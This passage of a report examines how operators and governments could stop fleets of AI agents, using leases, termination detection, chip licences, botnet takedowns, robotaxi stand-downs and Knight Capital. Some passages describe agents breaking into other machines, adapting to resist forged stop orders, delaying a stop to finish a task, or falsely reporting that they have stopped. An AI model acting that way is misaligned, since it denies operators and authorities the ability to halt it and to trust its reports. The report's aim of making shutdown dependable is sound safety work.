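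Attackers could steal IDs, and leaked records of ID use could show them which agents are worth targeting. IDs also work only where other parties recognise them. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments and says services should still admit instances without an ID. Under that policy, an unregistered purchasing agent could keep buying.

A service can also stop agents without identifying them if it gives agents a separate entrance. Chan and colleagues call this an "agent channel" and suggest that a service could close it during an emergency while people continue to use the ordinary website. A supplier that did so would block the purchasing fleet's unregistered copies along with the listed ones. It would also block every other customer's agents and miss any agent that used the ordinary website.

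Outsiders who discover an agent need a way to reach its operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) argues that different parties hold different parts of the evidence connecting an agent to its operator, though agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. In July, Hugging Face had no standard way to use the traffic it received to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. A freight company that noticed a stray sub-agent on its servers would have the same problem.

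### The two generals problem

Even with a complete list, the head of purchasing has to send her order over a network that may lose the order or the reply. Computer scientists call an extreme version of this difficulty the two generals problem. Two armies must attack a city together, because either would lose alone. Their generals can communicate only through messengers, any of whom the enemy may capture.

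Suppose the purchasing company and the freight company want to stop their agents at the same time. If only one does, either goods pile up or lorries arrive with nothing to collect, so neither company will stop unless it is sure that the other will. The purchasing company proposes two o'clock, but it doesn't know whether the message arrived until the freight company confirms. The freight company then doesn't know whether its confirmation arrived. If the purchasing company acknowledges the confirmation, it is unsure again, because it doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived.

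No finite exchange of messages can remove the doubt. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose some exchange does work, and take the one that needs the fewest messages to arrive.
2. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so will act the same way in either case.
3. The receiver must also act the same way without it, because otherwise one company might stop alone.
4. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked. That contradicts the first step.

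Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the result in 1975, with two groups of gangsters in place of the generals.

An ordinary stop order is easier, because an agent can stop whether or not the head of purchasing knows it received the order. A single reply is enough to confirm that it did. But no number of messages between them can guarantee that she will get a reply.

An operator can improve the odds of reaching every agent by sending the order more than once. If the network loses one message in ten at random, about 4 of the 4,000 agents will miss all three copies of an order sent three times. With six copies, the chance that even one agent misses them all falls to about 0.4 per cent. Real losses are seldom random, though, and an agent behind a broken router will miss every copy.

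In the two generals problem, the generals trust each other and only the messengers are unreliable. In a real fleet, a reply might also be wrong. An agent's software could report that the agent has stopped when the agent has only received the order.

### Telling a slow machine from a dead one

Suppose a host that normally responds within a second stops responding at 10:05. Head office cannot tell whether the host has crashed, which would have stopped its agent, whether it is overloaded and about to respond, or whether it has lost its connection to head office while its agent continues to buy from suppliers.

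The usual remedy is a timeout, after which the software treats a silent machine as dead. If the timeout is 30 seconds, the software will sometimes treat a busy machine as dead. If it is an hour, the software will make fewer mistakes, but the operator will learn of a real crash an hour late. If there is no upper limit on how long a message can take, no timeout is long enough to prove that a machine has died.

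Distributed systems work in practice because many tasks can tolerate some wrong guesses. In 1996 Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg published a method for a group of machines to reach agreement using a "failure detector", an abstract version of a timeout. The detector may wrongly flag healthy machines at first, as long as it eventually flags every crashed machine and permanently stops flagging at least one healthy one. The method also needs more than half of the machines to keep working. It doesn't help the head of purchasing much, because the detector's output doesn't show when its mistakes have ended.

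The head of purchasing's mistakes are also more dangerous than those of an engineer trying to keep a website online. An engineer who wrongly concludes that a server is dead and starts another ends up with a spare server. If the head of purchasing makes the same mistake about an agent, she counts it as stopped while it keeps buying. If she also starts a replacement, the two agents may order the same oranges.

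Chandra and Toueg assume that a faulty machine simply stops. Their method doesn't cover Byzantine faults, in which a machine sends false reports or sends different reports to different observers.

### Finding out whether all the work has ended

Agents can give work to one another, so checking them one at a time can wrongly suggest that they have all stopped. Suppose the company's software checks agent A at 10:00 and finds it idle. At 10:01, agent B gives A a job and then becomes idle. At 10:02, the software checks B and finds it idle too. Each result was correct at the time of the check, but A is now working.

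Termination detection is the problem of establishing that every process is idle and that no message is still on its way to wake one up. In 1980 Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published an algorithm that solves it for work that spreads from a single starting point. Each process follows these rules:

- When a process that is not yet involved receives a job, it joins as a "child" of the sender and holds back its acknowledgement.
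- If it receives another job while it is involved, it acknowledges that job at once.
- When it is idle and has received an acknowledgement for every job it gave out, it acknowledges its first job and leaves.
- When the process that started everything is idle and has all its acknowledgements, the whole computation has ended.

In the following run, a purchasing agent starts a freight agent and a price agent, and both give work to a lorry agent. The right-hand columns show how many acknowledgements each agent is still waiting for.

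| Step | What happens | Purchasing | Freight | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The purchasing agent gives jobs to the freight and price agents | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The freight agent gives the lorry agent a job | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | The price agent also gives the lorry agent a job, and the lorry agent acknowledges it at once | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | The price agent finishes and acknowledges its job | 1 | 1 | 0 |
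| 5 | The freight agent finishes its own work and waits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | The lorry agent finishes both jobs and acknowledges the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | The freight agent acknowledges its job | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the purchasing agent has finished its own work by step 7, it can conclude that everything has ended. Someone who inspected the freight agent at step 5 would have found it idle, but it had not yet sent its acknowledgement, which shows that work was continuing below it. The quick acknowledgement at step 3 doesn't cause a mistake either, because the lorry agent must still send one to the freight agent.

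The algorithm detects when work has ended but does not stop it. It also depends on every participant following the rules, including agents at other companies. If the lorry agent crashed at step 5, the purchasing agent would wait forever, which is inconvenient but safe because nobody would wrongly announce that the work was over. A false acknowledgement is worse. If the lorry agent acknowledged its first job while it was still booking lorries, the purchasing agent would declare the work over too early.

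The same error can occur without dishonesty. In the case Zhu and Wang constructed, a queue had accepted a message that could later lead to a purchase. If the queue's software acknowledges the job when it stores the message, rather than when a worker finishes the job, the count reaches zero too early.

Dijkstra and Scholten also assume that only a message can wake an idle process. A timer set to start a new agent later breaks that assumption, and an unregistered copy of an agent was never part of the tree. Their algorithm would signal that the work had ended even if such a timer were still set or such a copy were still running.

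### Leases

The methods above all depend on replies, but an operator can also set agents to stop when they hear nothing. Gray and Cheriton developed this idea for shared files in *Leases* (1989). A workstation that fetched a file from a server could use its own copy for, say, ten seconds without checking whether the file had changed. During that time, the server let nobody change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation didn't respond, the server waited until the ten seconds were up before allowing the change.

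Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, in which the server notified workstations when a file changed. If it couldn't reach a workstation, it went ahead with the change, and the workstation might use out-of-date data for up to ten minutes before checking. An operator that relies on stop orders has much the same problem with an agent it can't reach.

Suppose every purchasing agent needs a ten-minute lease to continue working. The head of purchasing ends all renewals at 10:05:00, just after one agent has renewed. The company regards that agent's lease as ending at 10:15:00. The agent must allow for the time the renewal took to arrive and for the possibility that its own clock runs slow. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the time it can safely use is:

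usable time = lease term − time for the renewal to arrive − allowance for clock error

If a renewal takes up to 2 seconds to arrive and the agent's clock could lose up to 5 seconds during the lease, the agent can count off 600 − 2 − 5 = 593 seconds from when the renewal arrives. An agent that receives the renewal at 10:05:02 stops by 10:15:00, even with the slowest clock the company allowed for. The company then knows that every agent bound by a lease has stopped, although none has replied.

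If the agent's clock lost a full minute, the guarantee would fail. The agent would still count 593 seconds but would run until 10:15:55, almost a minute after the company believed it had stopped. A fast clock on the company's side would also be dangerous, because the company would declare the lease over too soon. The opposite errors only make agents stop early or renew more often than necessary. Gray and Cheriton considered clock failures much less common than crashes and lost connections.

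Leases also help with forgotten agents. For widely used files, Gray and Cheriton suggest that the server send renewals to all workstations at once and keep no record of who holds a lease. When someone wants to change a file, the server leaves it out of the next renewal and waits for the existing leases to expire. A forgotten sub-agent would likewise stop when renewals ended, if its developers had built it to need them.

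Short leases need not create much extra traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's model of a file server, with no sharing between workstations, a ten-second lease cut checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked every time.

The larger drawback is that a lost connection also stops healthy agents. In a fleet of 4,000 purchasing agents, if one in 200 lost its connection for longer than its lease, 20 healthy agents would stop on a typical day. A longer lease would keep agents running through more of these faults but, like a longer-lived token, would give a faulty agent more time to place orders.

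Gray and Cheriton's guarantee doesn't cover a holder that ignores the end of its lease. The bomber crews of 1958, who turned back unless they heard a "go" word, likewise had to be willing to do so. A lease is therefore stronger when something other than the agent enforces it, for example when a supplier refuses an expired token.

### Chips that need a current licence

An agent running on a stolen or downloaded model may have no lease. It still needs a chip, so some researchers have proposed putting the lease on the chip. Nitzberg's version is a keep-alive signal that would have to reach each data-centre chip every minute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, set out an earlier version in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024).

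The CNAS proposal would put a security module in each high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its basic software was up to date and, where the rules required one, the chip had a current operating licence. The chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. CNAS wanted this mainly to enforce US export controls, for instance against someone who had acquired chips illegally, and saw international agreements on AI as a later use. Stopping a fleet of agents would be another use of the module.

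According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), such a chip has to stop by default because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, physically shielded and in unknown places. Petrie's design would put thousands of small circuits on each chip, each controlling some essential function. Each circuit has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises with each valid licence, and falls by one with every operation. When the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks its function. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of a large AI chip.

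Choosing how long permission to run should last is as difficult for chips as for agents. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a data centre has time to restore a broken connection. Agents on those chips could then keep working for days after the authorities stopped issuing licences. With Nitzberg's signal, agents would stop within about a minute of losing it, but a network fault of that length would also stop them.

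A chip licence also affects everything that runs on the chip, including other customers' agents and work that involves no agents. Petrie mentions licences that permit only particular models or workloads as a possibility for future research.

Nobody could introduce such a system quickly. CNAS found that AI chips already had many of the necessary features, but that commercial versions of these features were not typically designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough. Until then, it suggested using chips that show signs of tampering and inspecting them occasionally. It also wanted a way to track who owns each chip, so this approach needs an inventory too. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie was more optimistic about a minimal version,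 which a software update might add to some existing chips within a year, but warned that it could be vulnerable to sophisticated physical attacks. New hardware would take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use would take longer.

NVIDIA opposes the idea. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it states that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and notes that they are also used in medical scanners and the systems that track aircraft. Part of this objection does not apply to the CNAS plan, which concentrates on data-centre chips and rejects secret back doors. NVIDIA was criticising controls that could disable a chip without its user's knowledge or consent. A published licence scheme would remove the secrecy, but an outside authority could still shut down a chip against its owner's wishes.

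Foreign buyers may not believe assurances in any case. China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether its H20 chips had back doors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*, and NVIDIA denied that they did. If a licence became compulsory on American chips, suspicious buyers could point to a real mechanism.

As of early December 2026, Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill that is much weaker than an operating licence. It would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congressional leaders have agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which has not yet passed. The bill's original text, published by the House China Select Committee, would have had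 the government study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The version before the House in March barred the required mechanisms from affecting how advanced chips work, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026).

Even tracking has been controversial. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that NVIDIA staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out AI computing power to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. A location check could reveal that a chip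 had been smuggled to China, but it could not identify or stop the agents running on it.

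## What have botnet takedowns shown about stopping software remotely?

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software and controls as a group, usually without the owners' knowledge. Police trying to stop one face much the same problem as a government trying to stop another party's agents. They have to reach many copies of a program at once, on other people's machines, without help from whoever controls it. Since 2011 police have done this several times by sending the program a command, which makes botnets the closest precedent for a stop order to software on machines that the sender doesn't own.

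### Coreflood

The Coreflood malware recorded what people typed, including their bank passwords. It had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade when the US government moved against it in April 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. Each infected computer regularly contacted a server for instructions. Coreflood went on collecting data when it got no reply, so seizing the servers would not have been enough. The department therefore obtained a temporary restraining order from a federal court and replaced the criminals' servers with its own, which answered infected computers in the United States with a command to stop.

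The command only made Coreflood stand down. The program tried to run again whenever someone restarted the computer, so the FBI had to keep a server running to stop it each time. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) measured the effect by counting the signals that infected computers sent each day. In ten days, signals from the United States fell by nearly 90 per cent. But signals from abroad, where the department had sent no stop command, fell by more than 75 per cent, so much of the decline must have had other causes. The department pointed to antivirus companies, which could catch up with Coreflood once it stopped updating itself, and to the warnings that owners received.

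The stop command was more clearly useful at one hospital network, where about 2,000 of 14,000 computers were infected. Because Coreflood was no longer running, staff could repair the damage without racing to stop the loss of data.

The FBI gave internet providers the addresses of infected customers and a notice to pass on, and it contacted hospitals, colleges, banks and other organisations directly. Owners could opt out if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. The FBI asked for written consent to delete the program permanently. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that 24 organisations consented and that the FBI sent their computers about 19,000 uninstall commands. In June the FBI told the court that it no longer needed its server. It acknowledged that Coreflood would start running again on computers that were still infected, but it expected the seizure of the criminals' internet domains to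 keep the criminals from collecting data from those computers.

### Permission to enter other people's computers

The Coreflood order was based on laws that let a federal court halt continuing fraud and the illegal interception of communications. When the U.S. Department of Justice (2017) sought a similar order against the Kelihos botnet, it cited Coreflood as a precedent.

Search warrants were harder to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) says the department complained that a large botnet could require simultaneous warrants in all 94 federal judicial districts. Since 2016, an amendment to Rule 41 of the criminal procedure rules has let one magistrate judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to inform the owners, though a judge can let them wait, generally for up to 30 days.

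The FBI used this rule against Emotet, which spread through spam and installed other malicious software. Eurojust and Europol announced in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) that authorities in eight countries, including Germany and Ukraine, had taken control of Emotet's infrastructure in January 2021. A foreign police force placed a file on one of the servers. Infected computers downloaded the file as part of Emotet's normal operation, and it cut them off from the criminals. In *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*, FBI agent Newman (2021) requested permission "out of an abundance of caution" in case the foreign officers' work counted as a joint operation. It was the FBI's fourth warrant application for Emotet, because the warrants expired within two weeks. Police servers recorded the computers' internet addresses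 so that the authorities could notify the owners.

The police removed Emotet itself from the computers later. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that the police file carried a command to uninstall it at 1 p.m. on 25 April, by each computer's own clock. A computer that never received the file would not have run the command. A bill published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, sets out clear powers for the federal police to avert cyberattacks, which suggests that its drafters found the existing powers unclear.

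In August 2023 the FBI removed Qakbot, a botnet that ransomware gangs paid to use, from victims' computers before telling them. With Coreflood, it had asked for consent before deleting anything. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) asked a judge for 14 days to send infected computers an uninstaller and for permission to delay telling the owners, arguing that early notice would reach the criminals and give them a chance to destroy evidence or change their behaviour. Several organisations, including the data-breach website Have I Been Pwned, helped the FBI inform victims afterwards.

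Lawyers disagree about how intrusive such commands are. In *Botnet Takedowns and the Fourth Amendment*, Zeitlin (2015) argued that the government could take further steps on infected computers without conducting a search or seizure under the Constitution. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described later FBI commands to hundreds of privately owned routers as an "intrusive step" and a new phase in the fight against botnets.

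Rule 41 would probably not help a government stop the shop chain's fleet of purchasing agents. Its botnet provision covers computers damaged by hacking, and the chain installed its agents deliberately. The provision might apply to agents that had broken into other people's machines, as OpenAI's did in July, if those machines were in enough districts.

### PlugX and the limits of a border

No single warrant could have covered PlugX, a program that hackers working for the Chinese state used for spying, because it had infected computers in more than 170 countries. One version copied itself onto USB drives, and all copies of that version contacted the same IP address. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia bought that address for $7, and within six months it had received connections from 2.5 million IP addresses, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found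 in more than 170 countries*.

Sekoia found that it could order the PlugX malware to delete itself, but left each country to decide whether to allow this on its territory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of their infections, 22 showed interest in removing them, and ten went ahead. The Hacker News (2024) reported that the countries that went ahead were not the worst affected, and that some limited the operation to particular networks.

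The United States ran its part under nine successive warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. The FBI notified the computers' owners through their internet providers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The government did not disclose the operation publicly until January, as The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers* noted. By then, the programs had been contacting for more than a year an address that no longer belonged to the hackers.

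### The computers that police did not reach

On the day the US government announced the Qakbot operation, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the government was removing Qakbot from "tens of thousands" of computers. NTD's *FBI, DOJ Delete Chinese Malware From Thousands of US Computers* gives the number of American addresses involved in the PlugX operation. The table compares these reports with the official figures.

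| Operation | Infections | Reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, United States, by 19 February 2021 | More than 45,000 computers | About 2,000 computers | Newman |
| Qakbot, worldwide, by 29 August 2023 | About 700,000 computers, 200,000 of them in the United States | Tens of thousands of computers | U.S. Department of Justice; Krebs on Security |
| PlugX, ten countries | 2.5 million addresses worldwide in six months | 5,539 addresses | The Record; The Hacker News |
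| PlugX, United States | More than 45,000 addresses | About 4,258 computers and networks | NTD; U.S. Department of Justice |

Dividing one column by the other would not give a success rate, because several computers can share an internet address and one computer can use several addresses over time. Some owners had presumably cleaned or thrown away their machines before the police command went out. The Emotet and Qakbot operations also continued after these counts were taken.

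Coreflood is missing from the table because nobody knew how many computers it was running on. The daily signals gave a poor count, since a computer restarted three times could send three signals and one that stayed off sent none. The FBI could have identified each machine by collecting data from it, but had chosen not to receive any. An authority may have good reasons to limit the data it collects from other people's computers, but it will then know less about how many it has missed.

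Every operation still missed some computers. Computers infected with Emotet had to be on and connected to receive the police file, and by mid-February thousands in the United States that had been infected within the past year had not received it. Repeated warrants gave those machines more chances to connect. More time would not have helped with PlugX on networks that have no internet connection, or on an unplugged USB drive, which could restart the infection if someone plugged it into a computer a year later. Sekoia also lacked permission to send its working PlugX command to computers in countries that had not agreed to the operation.

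The Qakbot uninstaller deleted Qakbot but did not remove ransomware or password-stealing software that Qakbot had already let in.

### WannaCry's accidental switch

WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days in May 2017. Each copy first tried to contact a particular unregistered web domain. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the domain to track the infections, without knowing that this would stop the program from running. Copies that got an answer from the domain shut themselves down, and the outbreak slowed sharply. Hutchins needed no warrant because he had sent nothing to anyone's computer.

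Copies that could not reach the domain kept running. Some were on isolated networks, and others were behind company web proxies that the program could not use. A few organisations made things worse by blocking the domain as malicious, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised against. Variants without a working domain check also appeared, and files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted.

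WannaCry and Coreflood both kept running when a broken connection cut them off from the server that could stop them. An agent on a lease does the opposite and stops when it can't reach its operator. Which machines still run a program after a shutdown attempt therefore depends partly on a choice its developers made long before anyone wanted to stop it.

### Why the programs obeyed

Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) attributes the success of the Coreflood takedown partly to the botnet's age. Many newer botnets checked that commands came from their controllers, but Coreflood did not, so it accepted commands from the FBI as well as from the criminals. PlugX had a similar weakness. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, warned that although the botnet was effectively dead, anyone who took over its address could send any command to the infected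 computers. Sekoia bought control of the address for $7, which gave it the ability to clean up those machines, but a criminal could have bought the same control and misused them.

Weak authentication explains the Qakbot takedown less well. The botnet's controllers encrypted their communications, but the FBI had broken into their computers and learned the keys, so it could send messages as if it were one of them.

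In all these cases, the stop order was forged, in that it did not come from the program's operator. An operator that protects its agents against forged orders also prevents the police from stopping them this way. If the operator then refuses to cooperate, a government would have to obtain the operator's key or cut off something the agents need, such as inference. Cutting off inference would work better against agents that depend on a provider for it than cutting off servers did against Coreflood, which needed nothing from outside to keep stealing passwords.

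### Programs that could not reason about the order

The Coreflood malware carried out commands without evaluating them, so the FBI could test a command on a few computers and expect much the same result on thousands. The FBI ran such a test before deleting PlugX and confirmed that the command did not interfere with the computers' legitimate functions. A test on a few AI agents would be much weaker evidence, because an agent might find a stop order suspicious or decide to finish its task first. In experiments by Biyani and colleagues, the same model obeyed one wording of a stop order far more often than another.

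Botnets also adapted only when their controllers changed them, which is why the FBI wanted to keep the Qakbot operation secret from a small group of people. Agents can adapt by themselves, as some of OpenAI's did in July when they began signing their messages. An authority that sent such agents an order could not assume they would treat its next message the same way.

The police also had far more time than the head of purchasing would have. Ten months passed between Sekoia's purchase of the PlugX address and the start of the French clean-up in July 2024. Takedowns still take long preparation. On 11 March 2026, authorities in France, the United States and the Netherlands acted against SocksEscort, a criminal service for disguising where internet traffic comes from. French prosecutors had opened their investigation 21 months earlier, in June 2024 (Paris Prosecutor's Office, 2026). If she had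 to wait that long to stop her agents, the shops would run out of money to buy oranges well before then.

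## When does stopping agents cause harm?

Agents do work that people want, so people lose something when agents are stopped. How much they lose depends partly on what the agents are doing when the order arrives. By contrast, when police switch off the Coreflood malware on an infected computer, the owner loses nothing useful.

Engineers call a condition a safe state if a system can stay in it without hurting anyone. A lift is in a safe state when it stands still with its brakes on. Stopping the chain reaction is not enough to put a nuclear reactor in a safe state, because the fuel keeps giving off heat and somebody has to keep cooling it.

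Suppose a purchasing agent buys oranges in two steps. It transfers the money, then sends the supplier a payment reference that releases the goods. Stopping the agent before the first step or after the second does little harm. If it is stopped between the two, the company has paid for oranges that rot in the supplier's warehouse.

In a hospital, an agent might read blood test results and page a doctor when one looks dangerous. If somebody stops the agent, the results still arrive, but nobody notices the dangerous ones unless the staff know to check. Stopping an agent that tells power plants when to raise their output would leave the grid's engineers even less time to take over.

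*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how developers of the most advanced models should respond when a model proves dangerous after release. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could cost lives or do serious economic damage. Developers and customers should therefore agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and write them into their contracts. But a contract doesn't guarantee that the fallback works, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that some customers may build inadequate ones. For example, a hospital that has relied on an agent to read test results for two years may have nobody left on the rota to read them.

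The developers who lost Fable 5 in June could at least switch to a weaker model. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, urges organisations to plan for a shutdown, which could disrupt work worldwide.

### The minimal risk condition

Makers of driverless cars call the nearest thing to a safe state on a road a minimal risk condition. J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a car cannot or should not finish its trip. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, uses J3016 to define which vehicles count as autonomous.

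A car may reach this condition by itself, and under an older definition in the *California Code of Regulations*, a remote operator may also be able to put it in this condition. The car doesn't need to have broken down. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of a driverless lorry that police direct onto a detour it was not designed to drive.

What counts as "minimal" depends on what the car can do at the time. A car can meet the J3016 definition by stopping in its own lane, pulling off the road or returning to its depot. The definition concerns crashes, so a stationary car can meet it while blocking an ambulance.

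### San Francisco's stalled robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. The Voice of San Francisco counted almost 1,600 "stoppages", so some cars may have been counted more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

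Nobody had ordered these cars to stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and the blackout produced so many requests that a backlog built up.

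Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so this example of how such a backlog grows uses invented numbers. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they answer 40 a minute. With 10 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a blackout raises that to 100 requests a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. A fleet of AI purchasing agents that ask a human buyer to approve any odd-looking price would create the same kind of backlog if a faulty price feed made every price look odd at once.

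The blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake or flood could freeze hundreds of robotaxis by cutting them off from the people who supervise them. A lease that simply halted a car when it lost contact would have the same drawback.

As the blackout went on, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. This deliberate stand-down used the cars' ability to drive, whereas the stalled cars had stayed where they were.

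It happened again on a smaller scale on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, says the cars travel in a long line and "the rest turn into paperweights" if the first doesn't know what to do.

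### California's orders to leave

California's emergency rules reflect this problem. They let local emergency officials send a company an electronic message that closes an area to driverless vehicles. The company must direct its fleet to leave the area within two minutes of getting the message, and no more of its vehicles may enter, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

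The order is to leave the area, because a car that stopped there immediately could block a fire engine. The company has two minutes to send the instruction, but a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to get out. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* quotes the underlying law as requiring the company to "issue direction to its fleet".

For cars that can't move, the rules require a way for emergency crews to take manual control and a link to the company that someone answers within 30 seconds. In one case during the blackout, Waymo took almost an hour to respond. In October, Moon (2026) reported in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state had since added a penalty for companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The ambulance's 40-minute delay in December would have exceeded that limit.

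### Waymo leaves the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. It let the cars' other operations continue. On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In another incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

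Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere, although the order covered only California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo continued tests with a specialist behind the wheel, as well as its city service, which provides more than half a million rides a week.

A complete shutdown might have caused deaths. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers across 270 million driverless miles. If that is right, sending its city passengers back to human drivers would probably lead to more injuries. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the figures are hard to interpret because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. They are also little help in judging whether the cars can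 handle a construction zone on a freeway.

Limiting a stop to one activity works only if the company has understood the fault. Waymo had already paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made changes and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department will now keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrective action has worked.

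### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Hesitating to stop software can also be ruinous. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The SEC, the US market regulator, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The program split each customer's order into smaller ones. When Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers, a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on this function, so the signal started it again. The function no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. It produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

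Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account but couldn't quickly find its source, because the account collected trades from several places.

The program kept trading while Knight's technology team searched for the fault. The team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, returning them to an earlier version. This spread the fault from one server to eight, because the same signal now switched on the old function on those seven too.

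Disconnecting the whole program would have stopped the trading without anyone having to find the fault. It would also have held up legitimate orders, since the program normally handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares. Knight had no procedure for making this choice, and the SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Some trading strategies elsewhere in the company shut down automatically when they passed a set limit on profits and losses.

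### What cancelling every order leaves behind

EU rules that took effect in January 2018 required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. Exchanges had to have one too, partly for cases where a technical problem prevents a firm from cancelling its own orders.

Such a function cancels offers to trade that nobody has accepted yet, but it doesn't reverse completed trades. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies that it had never meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, so it would have to buy them later at the market price. Cancelling the outstanding orders would not have changed either position, and it would have prevented further trades only if Knight had also blocked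 new orders.

Cancelling all of a trading agent's orders can make its position riskier. Suppose the agent has bought 10,000 shares at $20 and placed a standing order to sell them if the price falls to $19, which should limit the loss to about $10,000. If someone cancels that order along with the rest, and the price falls to $15 before anyone notices, the loss is $50,000.

Similarly, the head of purchasing could stop the excess from growing by cancelling every order that suppliers haven't accepted, but the shops would still own the oranges they had bought. If she also cancelled the agents' requests to return some of them, the shops would be worse off.

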